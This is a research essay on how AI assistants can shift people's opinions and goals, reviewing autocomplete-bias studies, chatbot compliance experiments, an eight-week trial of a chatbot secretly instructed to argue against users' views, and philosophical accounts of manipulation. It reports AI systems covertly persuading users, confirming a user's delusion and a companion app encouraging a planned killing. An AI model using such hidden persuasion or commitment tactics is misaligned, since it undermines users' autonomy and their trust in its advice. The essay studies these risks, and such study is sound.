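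The best evidence for adoption comes from the group that read the arguments as a list. The list changed opinions less than the suggestions did, so Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the assistant's influence comes from people working its views into their own writing. The abstract of an earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, claimed only that the added information did not fully explain the influence. The earlier claim seems better supported, because a list also differs from autocomplete in other ways. People can skim a list, but a suggestion appears where they are looking while they decide what to write next.

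*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment to show how much attention the suggestions take up. People with an assistant took about 250 seconds to write their essays, and suggestions were on screen for about 110 of those seconds. Bhat and colleagues compared this with how often people pause when writing alone, and estimate that writers spent at least 37 seconds evaluating suggestions. Repeatedly deciding whether one agrees with an argument could well be more persuasive than reading it once in a list, even for someone who then writes nothing.

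Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of them writing. Many had stopped asking themselves what they thought about social media and instead asked whether they agreed with the latest suggestion. They often accepted anything that didn't contradict their views. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of suggestions about its harms because they "weren't wrong". A few came to trust the assistant enough to accept sentences before they had finished reading them.

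One interviewee's account sounds a lot like commitment. This person accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, then felt a need to support it with personal experience: "I wanted to elaborate on 'why' I said it." Explaining the sentence may have an effect similar to that in the choice-blindness experiments, where attitudes moved further when people explained answers they hadn't given. But the account could also describe self-persuasion on a topic chosen by software.

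#### People who accepted nothing

About 30 per cent of participants in the first 2026 experiment accepted none of the assistant's text, yet Dolan reports that their opinions shifted as well. That would not be expected if opinions shifted only because people adopted what they had written. Science News gives a single figure for the shift among everyone who saw the suggestions, so the opinions of those who accepted none may have shifted less than the average.

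People who accepted nothing are not a random sample of participants, but the resulting bias probably made the shift look smaller. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true in 2026, those who accepted nothing started further from the assistant's position than the control group did, and the suggestions had to make up that difference before any shift could show.

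An assistant can influence people even if they don't copy its words. Williams-Ceci suggests that seeing the suggestions may be enough, which would favour the information view. But someone can reject every suggested word and still write about the suggested ideas. Bhat and colleagues found that the topics of the suggestions predicted the topics of the essays, even after allowing for text that people had accepted directly. One interviewee said they would never have thought of misinformation or hate speech unprompted. Someone like that might write an essay against social media entirely in their own words, and self-perception theory would predict that it affects them at least as much as an essay with borrowed text. The finding that people can be influenced without copying therefore rules out only the simplest self-perception explanation, in which all the influence comes from the text they accept.

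The essay topics matched the suggested topics partly because a language model continues whatever the writer has started. But the researchers chose each assistant's position at random, and people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, so the suggestions must also have influenced what people wrote about.

#### Two further tests

Two of the interviewees disliked the assistant's position and wrote against it. If people adopt what they write, spending five minutes rebutting the assistant should move them away from its position, but if exposure to that position matters more, they should move towards it. The second 2026 experiment recorded opinions in advance, so researchers could use its essays to check this, although people who argue back presumably hold firmer views to begin with.

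Self-perception theory predicts that a warning, like payment, should weaken the effect, because writers can then blame the software for the slant of their essays. The researchers found no weakening from warnings, which I think is modest evidence against self-perception as the cause. The evidence would be stronger if people had accepted that the assistant influenced them, because someone who thinks an essay is all their own work has no reason to blame the software for its slant.

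A cleaner experiment would vary whose opinion the essay expresses. Half the participants would write their own views with a biased assistant, and half would use the same assistant to finish a stranger's essay. Both groups would read and judge similar suggestions, but only the first would present the result as their own opinion. If the first group's views shifted more, the most likely reason would be that they had adopted the suggestions as their own. Until someone runs a test like this, the evidence shows that biased suggestions change opinions and that new information probably doesn't explain all of the change, but it doesn't show that pressure to be consistent explains the rest.

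#### Text that feels like one's own

A written statement can commit the writer only if they regard it as their own. People seem quite ready to regard AI text as their own. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, then edited an AI-generated version until they were satisfied. They preferred the AI version in 63 per cent of 4,503 cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

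That is about a third of all cases. Saving effort can't explain the preference, because the writers had already done the work. The preference doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed, since the AI version may often have expressed the same opinion more clearly. But it suggests that if an assistant drafted the graduate's line, the graduate might well accept it as a description of who they are.

### Small requests from chatbots and websites

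People in the writing experiments were not asked to do anything afterwards. The foot-in-the-door technique follows a small request with a larger one, and Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2021) tested it with a chatbot in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*. They recruited Germans through Facebook groups and told them to ask a bank's chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked some people to rate the conversation by clicking one to five stars. It then asked everyone whether they would fill in a five-to-seven-minute questionnaire.

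The researchers also varied how human the chatbot seemed. The human-like version introduced itself as Alex, said hello and goodbye, asked how people were and responded to their answers. It spoke in the first person and asked for feedback to help it improve. The percentages below show how many people agreed to the questionnaire.

| | Plain chatbot | Human-like chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire request only | 63% | 84% |
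| Star rating first | 77% | 95% |

The star rating appeared to raise agreement by 14 points with the plain chatbot and 11 with the human-like one. But unlike Freedman and Fraser, the researchers removed the 22 people who refused the small request, which left only the more obliging people in those groups.

A rough calculation suggests that the removal could account for the whole effect. Suppose about half of the original 179 people were in the star-rating groups, and none of the 22 people removed would have agreed to the questionnaire. Then roughly 58 out of 90 people in those groups would have agreed, or about 65 per cent, compared with about 74 per cent of the people who received no small request. The technique would have helped only if more than a third of the people who wouldn't click on a star had agreed to several minutes of questions.

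The result for human-like cues is more reliable, because the missing refusers don't affect the comparison among people who received no small request. In that group, 84 per cent agreed when the chatbot was human-like and 63 per cent when it was plain. The researchers excluded another 97 people for failing checks, including some on whether they had noticed the chatbot's design, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the gap suggests that people can feel some social pressure from software even when they know it is software. That matters for the graduate's weekly reports, which would be easy to ignore if nobody felt any obligation to a program.

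Adam and colleagues found no sign that the star rating worked better when people felt more human contact. They infer that the technique works because people want to be consistent. However, their final sample had only 153 people, and it is hard to explain an effect before establishing that it exists. The conversation also ended as soon as people answered the request, so the researchers counted promises rather than completed questionnaires.

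In an older experiment without conversation, *Fund-Raising on the Web*, Guéguen and Jacob (2001) emailed 1,008 people inviting them to a website supporting a humanitarian organisation. Some visitors saw a petition before a request for a donation, while others saw only the donation request. Seeing the petition first made visitors more likely to comply with the donation request.

*Marketing électronique*, a report by the same research group (Pénard, Leguel and colleagues), gives figures for a test with this design. In the petition group, 12.1 per cent of people opened the donation page and 5.2 per cent clicked a link to a charity where they could give, compared with 3.3 per cent and 1.3 per cent in the control group. Among people who opened the donation page, 44 per cent of the petition group and 40 per cent of the control group clicked the link. The petition seems to have led more people to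 open the page without making them much more willing to give once they were there. These figures count clicks on a charity link, so they don't show how many people donated.

These results deserve little weight for another reason. Retraction Watch's *Five studies from "Bust Size and Hitchhiking" author retracted* (2025) reports that a journal retracted five of Guéguen's papers that February, citing implausible methods and data among other problems. Nick Brown, a researcher who has examined Guéguen's work, thinks dozens of the papers have problems. Guéguen's university cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019, and the petition study isn't among the five retracted papers. But a fourfold increase from one petition is far more than the technique usually achieves, and someone else should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

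Both studies predate today's language models. Adam and colleagues' chatbot chose from prepared answers, and Guéguen and Jacob's website had no AI. A current assistant can remember users and tailor its replies to them, which might make the technique more effective but might also make it easier to recognise.

The closest newer test is the commitment strategy in Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' petition experiment. However, the pledge and the request to sign came in the same conversation, along with everything else the AI system said. A study closer to the lawn-sign design would have a language model ask randomly chosen people for something small, then have a different organisation make the large request two weeks later.

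### How much of the graduate's story has been tested

The table compares each step in the graduate's story with the nearest experiment in which software did the asking or suggesting.

| Step | Nearest experiment | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant prompts a line about who the graduate is | Writing assistants changed people's opinions and the topics they wrote about | Whether the line changes how the graduate sees themselves |
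| The graduate agrees to an hour of tutoring | People agreed to a chatbot's questionnaire or signed a petition | Whether writing the line makes agreement more likely |
| The graduate reports back every week | Human-like cues made people more willing to help a chatbot once | Whether people feel answerable to software for months |
| The hour grows to an afternoon | The star-rating and online petition studies, both weak | Whether people accept a series of growing requests that take real effort |
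| The graduate applies for teacher training | No close match | Whether a new goal forms and outlasts the assistant's requests |

The evidence is strongest for the first step, and one experiment involved writing much like the line the graduate wrote. In a study summarised in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, 200 people wrote introductions of themselves with an assistant that favoured talk of their interests, their work or hospitality. The results suggest that this changed what people chose to write about. The graduate's assistant did something similar by asking them to start from a time when they were useful to somebody. If it had asked about a time they solved a tricky problem, they might have written a line that suited accountancy just as well. But the study looked at what people wrote, so it doesn't show whether they came to see themselves differently.

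Writing can also make people harder to influence. The same repository describes a study of 104 Facebook users choosing security and privacy settings. Those who did some reflective writing were less likely to accept suggested settings. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, so he knows the idea started with him. If the graduate had written freely about both careers before opening the assistant, they might have been less open to its suggestions.

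The connections between the steps are the least tested part. The writing experiments measured only opinions, and the chatbot experiment began with a request, so neither shows whether writing a sentence about oneself makes a person more likely to give up a Saturday. The effect is plausible, though, because self-perception should matter most for someone as undecided as the graduate.

Tutoring also differs from accepting a suggestion because it lets the graduate find out what teaching is like, which could stop the sequence early. After an hour in the library, someone who has just written that they help people understand things may discover that they can't explain fractions to a stranger and don't enjoy trying. Writing an essay about fracking doesn't give the writer a similar chance to find out whether fracking is a good idea.

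## Whether the influence adds up in everyday use

The graduate changed course over a winter, but most of the experiments described so far ended within an hour. Sceptics think AI systems influence people much less in everyday life than those experiments suggest, because people seldom have the kind of conversation that persuades them. Others think changes too small to notice can add up over months of use. Only a few studies have followed people long enough to help decide between these views.

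### The sceptics' case

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Researchers get that attention by paying participants. Simon cites an estimate that winning over one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with a language model and about $100 by traditional methods. Generating the model's text costs almost nothing, so most of the $48 to $75 presumably goes to reaching voters.

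Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects outside the laboratory and finds hardly any. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90 per cent of that spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters texted.

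Foreign influence operations have done no better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli calls the laboratory studies "easy-mode persuasion" because their participants volunteer to read long, dense messages and trust the source by default.

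The election results are weak evidence, because so many things move votes that a real effect of a point or two could easily go undetected, and because a generated video isn't a conversation. The texting figures are stronger evidence, because they show how few people will talk to a campaign's chatbot without being paid.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI systems persuade somewhat better than an average person but less well than an average professional. Linch describes one exception, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The accounts seem to have been better at changing minds than about 98 per cent of human users. This fits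 the sceptics' explanation quite well, because people on that forum have already agreed to pay attention.

Getting attention is a much smaller problem for an assistant that people open by choice. A campaign has to interrupt voters, whereas the graduate went to the assistant for career advice. Tadepalli limits the argument to political and social media persuasion, and Simon writes about influence through reasons, which he distinguishes from manipulation. An assistant is more likely to be limited by how rarely its users bring up the subject on which it would influence them.

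### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued on the quiet

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much influence an assistant has when people use it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, much like the commercial ones, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Everyone used the ordinary version for four weeks, to get used to it and come to trust it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks:

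- **Stealth (1,422 people):** the chatbot argued against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening.
- **Control (1,106 people):** the chatbot had no such instruction.
- **Single conversation (632 people):** the chatbot had no such instruction, but the final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

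The stealth instruction was for the chatbot to add one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and to add nothing if no opening arose. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. They paid every participant $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across the subject of basic income. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. The average person in the stealth group had about 65 conversations, and basic income came up in roughly two of them.

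| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's side, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a yes-or-no measure of support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount of text about basic income in a conversation that raised it | 54 words | 212 words |

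The stealth effect was only just distinguishable from zero, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.069. It also showed no sign of growing over seven weekly surveys. The estimated effect on a single question about basic income stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations, and no estimate differed clearly from zero.

Rarity explains only part of the gap between the two methods. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 even among people who heard the chatbot's case because they were in the stealth group. They also used conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The third of people with the most predicted openings heard its case 2.4 times as often as the third with the fewest, but moved no further. The researchers seem right to suggest that an aside in a conversation about something else is much weaker than a sustained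 argument.

The stealth group was also slightly more likely than the control group to say the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. They didn't use it noticeably less during the eight weeks, but a company that tried this on real customers could lose some of them.

The timing of the measurements favours the open conversation. The researchers measured its effect within minutes, when it was strongest, while most of the stealth group's exposure was older. They cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the stealth effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

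### What the experiment leaves untested

The chatbot hid its aim, but it still gave reasons. It didn't ask anyone to write about themselves, agree to a small task or report back. The experiment measured people's opinions on one national policy, which they can hold for years without acting on them. It is strong evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change political opinions by adding a line to its chatbot's instructions, but it provides little evidence about commitment or personal goals.

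Someone trying to influence a personal goal would also find openings more easily than someone trying to influence a vote. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from September 2026 in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with its assistant, Claude. In a December 2025 sample that Anthropic analysed, about 38 per cent of conversations concerned education or careers, though that category must include a lot of homework. An assistant that asks for weekly reports also creates its own openings. The graduate's assistant had already arranged to ask about teaching, so the graduate didn't have to bring it up.

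Whether small effects add up depends on how often they occur and how quickly they fade. Suppose each conversation shifts a person's goals by d, and a fraction r of the shift remains by the next one. After many conversations, the total shift approaches d ÷ (1 − r). If half remains each time, the total never exceeds twice the effect of one conversation.

A side experiment by Velez and colleagues gives a rough value for r. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view to some and a balanced view to others. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the effect faded at a steady rate, about 84 per cent would survive each week. Weekly conversations of equal strength would then eventually have just over six times the effect of a single conversation.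 Monthly conversations, which is roughly how often the stealth group heard about basic income, would have only about twice the effect.

This calculation is only illustrative, since hearing the same arguments again would probably have less effect than hearing them the first time. Estimates of how much the effect fades also vary. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the gap between a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one was 0.107 on the study's index of persuasion right after the conversations and 0.128 two weeks later. That shows no sign of fading, but only about 50 people took part.

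Commitment might add up differently, because people can renew it themselves. Each hour at the library gives the graduate another reason to see themselves as someone who teaches, even if the assistant says nothing new. Nobody has measured r for commitment.

### Preferences that shifted without an argument

A month-long study found that people's preferences changed even though nobody had argued for the change. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), conducted with OpenAI, followed 981 people who talked to an AI system for five minutes a day. Some had personal conversations, some had non-personal ones, and others could talk about anything. People's preferences about whom to talk to about personal issues shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

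In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI system, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Five minutes with an AI system made people more willing to choose one afterwards, including people who had asked for a human. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day study of 992 people seeking advice, similarly reports that personalised assistants changed how people sought advice and shared information, compared with an assistant that wasn't personalised.

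These results are closer to the graduate's hour of tutoring than to a debate about basic income, because people tried something and then wanted more or less of it. That could be ordinary learning, since someone who expected a machine to be cold and found it kind has gained evidence about machines. Preferring one listener to another also isn't a goal, but it could lead to one, because people who take personal problems to an assistant give it more chances to influence what they do next.

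### Theories of drift and emerging goals

*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of how influence builds up. It defines drift as a gradual, often unnoticed move away from a baseline to a state that a person would not typically reach alone. Drift can be cognitive, affecting beliefs, confidence and what people accept as evidence, or behavioural, affecting what they do, such as how much they delegate to an AI system and whether they check its answers.

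On this account, people's existing beliefs shape the questions they ask, the assistant adapts its answers to those beliefs, and people trust the answers enough to stop checking them. They ask a narrower range of questions and become more confident without any new information. A graduate who leaned slightly towards teaching might stop asking whether to teach and ask only which course to take, even though no single answer had argued for teaching.

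Lopez-Lopez and colleagues present their framework as a set of conjectures, drawing on other people's studies without testing it themselves. The eight-week experiment doesn't test it either, because the stealth chatbot argued against people's views, whereas drift is supposed to come from an assistant that goes along with them. A test for drift would need a control group to show where people would have ended up without the assistant.

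The idea of a baseline is also hard to apply when someone hasn't decided what they want. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Boundaries of Automation* that in some tasks, the standard of success takes shape only as a person works with the AI system. They call this target emergence. For example, someone designing a product may start out caring equally about quality and cost, then see that the available options all cost about the same and decide that quality matters more. Before seeing the options, they had no settled view for the assistant to discover.

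Fourati and colleagues use this idea to explain why people will still have a role when AI systems are highly capable, and they don't present it as a danger. But it also implies that an assistant can influence people's goals without arguing. They mention the compromise effect, in which adding an extreme option makes a middle one more attractive. An assistant that offered the graduate a choice between accountancy, part-time tutoring and two years at a remote village school could make tutoring look like a sensible compromise. The theory is plausible for an undecided person, but it doesn't show how often people's larger aims form this way.

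*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals form a hierarchy, in which lower-level goals are supposed to serve higher-level ones. People can lose some control by replacing productive goals with unproductive ones, or by becoming unable to revise a goal that no longer works. This could happen well before any AI system becomes smarter than people.

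Suppose the graduate's higher goal is to be useful to others while earning enough to help their parents. Teaching might serve that goal. But if the graduate keeps adding hours mainly to have something good to report each week, they are no longer pursuing the lower-level goal for the sake of the higher one. Asking whether a goal still serves a person's higher aims is a clearer test than asking whether it has changed, because a new goal can serve those aims better than the old one did. The test stops working if the higher aims shift as well. Chin and colleagues offer a conceptual framework and do not measure how often lower-level goals stop serving higher aims or how often the higher aims themselves shift.

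### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025. They call people disempowered when their beliefs become inaccurate, their value judgements stop being authentically theirs, or their actions no longer match their values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment.

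One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the second model's ratings fell within one level of a human's.

| Potential for | An example of the severe form | Rate of the severe form |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a user's delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
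| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild forms were much more common, with each type appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. Even low rates would affect many people. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

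The assistant rarely pushed users towards an aim of its own. Users asked what to do, whether they were in the wrong, or what to text a partner, and it told them. In the belief cases, the problem usually got worse during the conversation, as users built on each confirmation and asked for another. In the other two types, it mostly stayed at the same level while users returned for more verdicts or instructions, which looks more like dependence than escalation.

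The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found evidence that people had adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and that people had acted out of line with their values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent messages that the assistant drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, the type of harm closest to a changed goal. But they could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and people whose values had shifted might see nothing to complain about.

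In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The sample doesn't follow individuals, so it can't show whether influence built up in any of them. The researchers say users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different users may have started leaving ratings. Conversations with this potential also got more thumbs-up ratings than average, which fits the worry about training on user feedback. However, ratings were below average when people showed signs of regretting what they had done.

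The researchers examined each conversation on its own, which is the main limitation for judging whether influence builds up. *Who's in Charge?* argues that small distortions compound because people who act on them end up in situations that reflect them, but its data can't show this happening. The method would probably also miss the version of the graduate's story in which the change happens in small steps. Its "none" rating covers conversations in which the assistant helps users clarify their own values and goals, and each of the graduate's weekly check-ins would look like that. The results also come from one company's assistant, and the company's own models did the rating.

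### The Chail case

Court cases can cover a longer period of someone's life, but cause and effect are even harder to establish from them. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with Sarai, a companion on the chatbot app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it encouraged him when he talked about his plan. In 2023, a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital.

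The case shows that a companion app responded with approval to Chail's plan to kill someone, but not that the app gave him the plan. He joined Replika only in early December 2021, and the court heard that he had already applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. He said he wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. The judge also accepted that he had become psychotic.

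The companion might still have strengthened his resolve. He told it that he was an assassin, and it kept responding as if that were true. The pressure to act consistently with what he had said about himself could have made it harder to back out. But his illness and isolation could also explain his behaviour, and nobody can know what he would have done without the app.

### A study that could measure changed goals

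*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists shifts in people's goals among the risks that may appear only over long use. It recommends combining conversation records with established questionnaires, including scales of basic values, given at intervals during the study. Randomised trials can show whether AI use causes such shifts, but people drop out of long trials, and those who know researchers are recording their chats may behave differently.

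The platform that Velez and colleagues built shows that such a trial is practical. A version that studied goals could recruit people facing an open decision, such as what to do after university or retirement, and randomly assign them to three groups for six months. One group would get an ordinary assistant. Another would get the same assistant with instructions to suggest small commitments and follow up on them, whatever direction the user seemed to favour. The control group would get no assistant from the researchers. Most of its members would presumably use AI already, so the researchers would have to record that use. Comparing the other groups with this one would therefore understate the effect of having an assistant.

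Before anyone got access to the assistant, participants would list their main goals in their own words, say what each was for, and record how much time and money they spent on it. They would repeat this every month, then again six months after the assistant stopped contacting them. Raters who didn't know which group people were in would judge whether each goal had stayed the same, changed or disappeared. Bank records or course enrolments could confirm some of the answers, with participants' permission.

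Answering the first survey might itself make people less likely to change their goals. Jakesch and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out an opening survey. Researchers who include one could skip it for a randomly chosen part of each group and compare everyone at the end. If the people who had written down their goals changed less, the researchers would know that the survey had affected the results.

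People's goals also change without AI. If a fifth of the control group took up a major new goal during the year, a study would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to a quarter in the other group. That is close to the size of the eight-week experiment, which lost about a fifth of its participants by the final survey. A year-long study would probably lose more, so it would need to start with more people.

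Last, the researchers would measure whether people endorse the change. Since a new goal can affect the answers people give at the end, the researchers could also ask participants at the start which kinds of influence they would accept, such as whether an assistant may bring up a goal unprompted or remind them of something they said weeks ago. At the end, participants would see their original list of goals and a record of what the assistant had done, and say whether they were happy with both the new goal and how they came to it. The hardest case to judge would be someone who approved of the goal but had ruled out the method at the start.

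## When it is wrong to change a person's goals without argument

A person can be glad of a new goal and still object to how they came by it. Judging such a case requires some view of what is wrong with changing people's goals without argument. Philosophers have mostly approached that question by asking what is wrong with manipulation, and they are far from agreeing. De Marco and Davies point out in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* that two book-length theories of manipulation appeared within months of each other in 2025. Robert Noggle, who wrote one, thinks manipulation is bad because it gets people to make mistakes, while Shlomo Cohen, who wrote the other, thinks it isn't even typically bad.

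### Process harm and outcome harm

Suppose the assistant falsely tells the graduate that applications for teacher training close at midnight. The graduate might check the college's website and ignore the warning, or they might apply in a panic. If they apply, they might spend two miserable years in a classroom or turn out to love the job.

Only the miserable version involves outcome harm. All three involve process harm as Akbulut and colleagues define it, because the wrong lies in how the assistant influences the person, whether or not it succeeds. If manipulation were wrong only because of its results, there would seem to be nothing wrong with the lie that failed or the lie that worked out well.

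They can say the failed lie was wrong because it could easily have hurt somebody, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still done wrong. But this explanation fails when the manipulator has good grounds for expecting a benefit. If the assistant had talked to the graduate every day for a year and could predict almost for certain that they would love teaching, the lie would very likely benefit them, and most graduates would still resent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few, if any, defenders of the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. It adds that showing that nudges do people good is not enough to settle the argument about them.

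*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that manipulation harms the way a person decides, whatever the outcome. It gives the hypothetical example of a well-meaning manipulator who subtly gets a man to eat better, exercise and work hard. The man is healthier and perhaps richer, but he no longer understands why he does what he does. The paper also quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might choose better, and feels the same "even more strongly" about decisions such as which career to follow.

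But their argument doesn't cover the failed lie. If the graduate checks the website and carries on as before, the lie hasn't damaged their decision. Process harm can therefore mean either damage to someone's thinking, which requires at least some success, or the disrespect of trying, even if the attempt fails. Akbulut and colleagues need the second meaning for their claim that failed attempts count. Their measure of propensity also fits that meaning, since it counts a system's attempts rather than the decisions they spoil.

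Even if the process matters, the consequences can sometimes justify manipulation. The encyclopedia's test case is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, and hardly anyone thinks he should let it explode instead. The philosopher Marcia Baron defends a presumption against manipulation rather than an absolute ban. On her view, the presumption doesn't apply in some settings, such as theatre and competitive games, and elsewhere a strong enough reason can outweigh it.

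Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong. He argues that no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case, and that much of it is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and get over their inhibitions. A host who distracts a nervous guest with a well-timed compliment does seem to be doing nothing wrong, but many people wouldn't call the compliment manipulation, so the argument depends partly on a broad definition. Deciding what somebody will do for a living is also very different from putting a dinner guest at ease.

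Harmful outcomes still matter. Harm makes manipulation within an abusive relationship much worse than a white lie, and it is easier to prove than disrespect, which may be why some laws against manipulative AI require it. But when the influence changes someone's goals, what counts as a loss can depend on whether we judge by the old goals or the new ones. Judging influence by its harm therefore works best for losses that are bad by either standard, such as debt, ill health or the end of a friendship.

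### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulating someone means intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. This explains why people feel played when they discover they have been manipulated. It also distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open.

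In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk replies with examples of manipulation that nobody hides. In one, from Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, from Moti Gorin, a worker is competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion. The worker drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, until she relapses and loses the promotion.

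Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use open guilt trips have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. They say that once someone knows about an influence, that knowledge becomes part of how the person decides, so strictly speaking the manipulation hasn't succeeded. This account might fit the father, but it doesn't fit the recovering alcoholic, who knows exactly what her rival is doing and relapses anyway. Consistency pressure can also work on people who are aware of it. A graduate may know that they are going to the library only because they have a report to file on Sunday.

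Whether awareness protects people is also an empirical question. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' writing experiments, warning people about the assistant's bias did not reduce its effect. Susser and colleagues say that a bare notice is not enough, and that people would have to understand who is manipulating them, how and why. An assistant that said "I ask for small commitments because they tend to stick" would not meet this demanding standard if it didn't also disclose that a training college was paying its maker.

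The other dispute is about why hidden influence would be wrong. Susser and colleagues say that it violates autonomy, the capacity to make meaningfully independent decisions, because it can lead people to act towards ends they haven't chosen or for reasons that aren't their own. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their paper, argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so only testing can show whether a technology deprives people of autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make a choice, and that manipulation is often benign. Her main example is the cultivation of romantic love, which often involves manipulation and may require it. But a person can make a choice and still have less control over it than they think, like the man with the improved diet, who chooses every meal.

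### Faulty states of mind

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting three levers inside another person: belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. People should believe and attend to what is true and relevant, most want to do what they think they have most reason to do, and have emotions that fit the situation. On this account, an influencer acts manipulatively by trying to move someone away from what the influencer considers the ideal settings, whether or not the attempt is hidden.

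For example, suppose Jill is worried that her employer is about to lay people off. She and Jack are discussing the holidays, which he wants to spend with his family, and he reminds her about the layoffs in the hope that she will be too anxious to argue. Everything he says is true, and Jill may see what he is doing. It is still manipulation, because her job has nothing to do with the holidays. If she were about to sign an expensive lease, the same reminder would be good advice. Unlike a list of forbidden techniques, Noggle's account can explain this difference.

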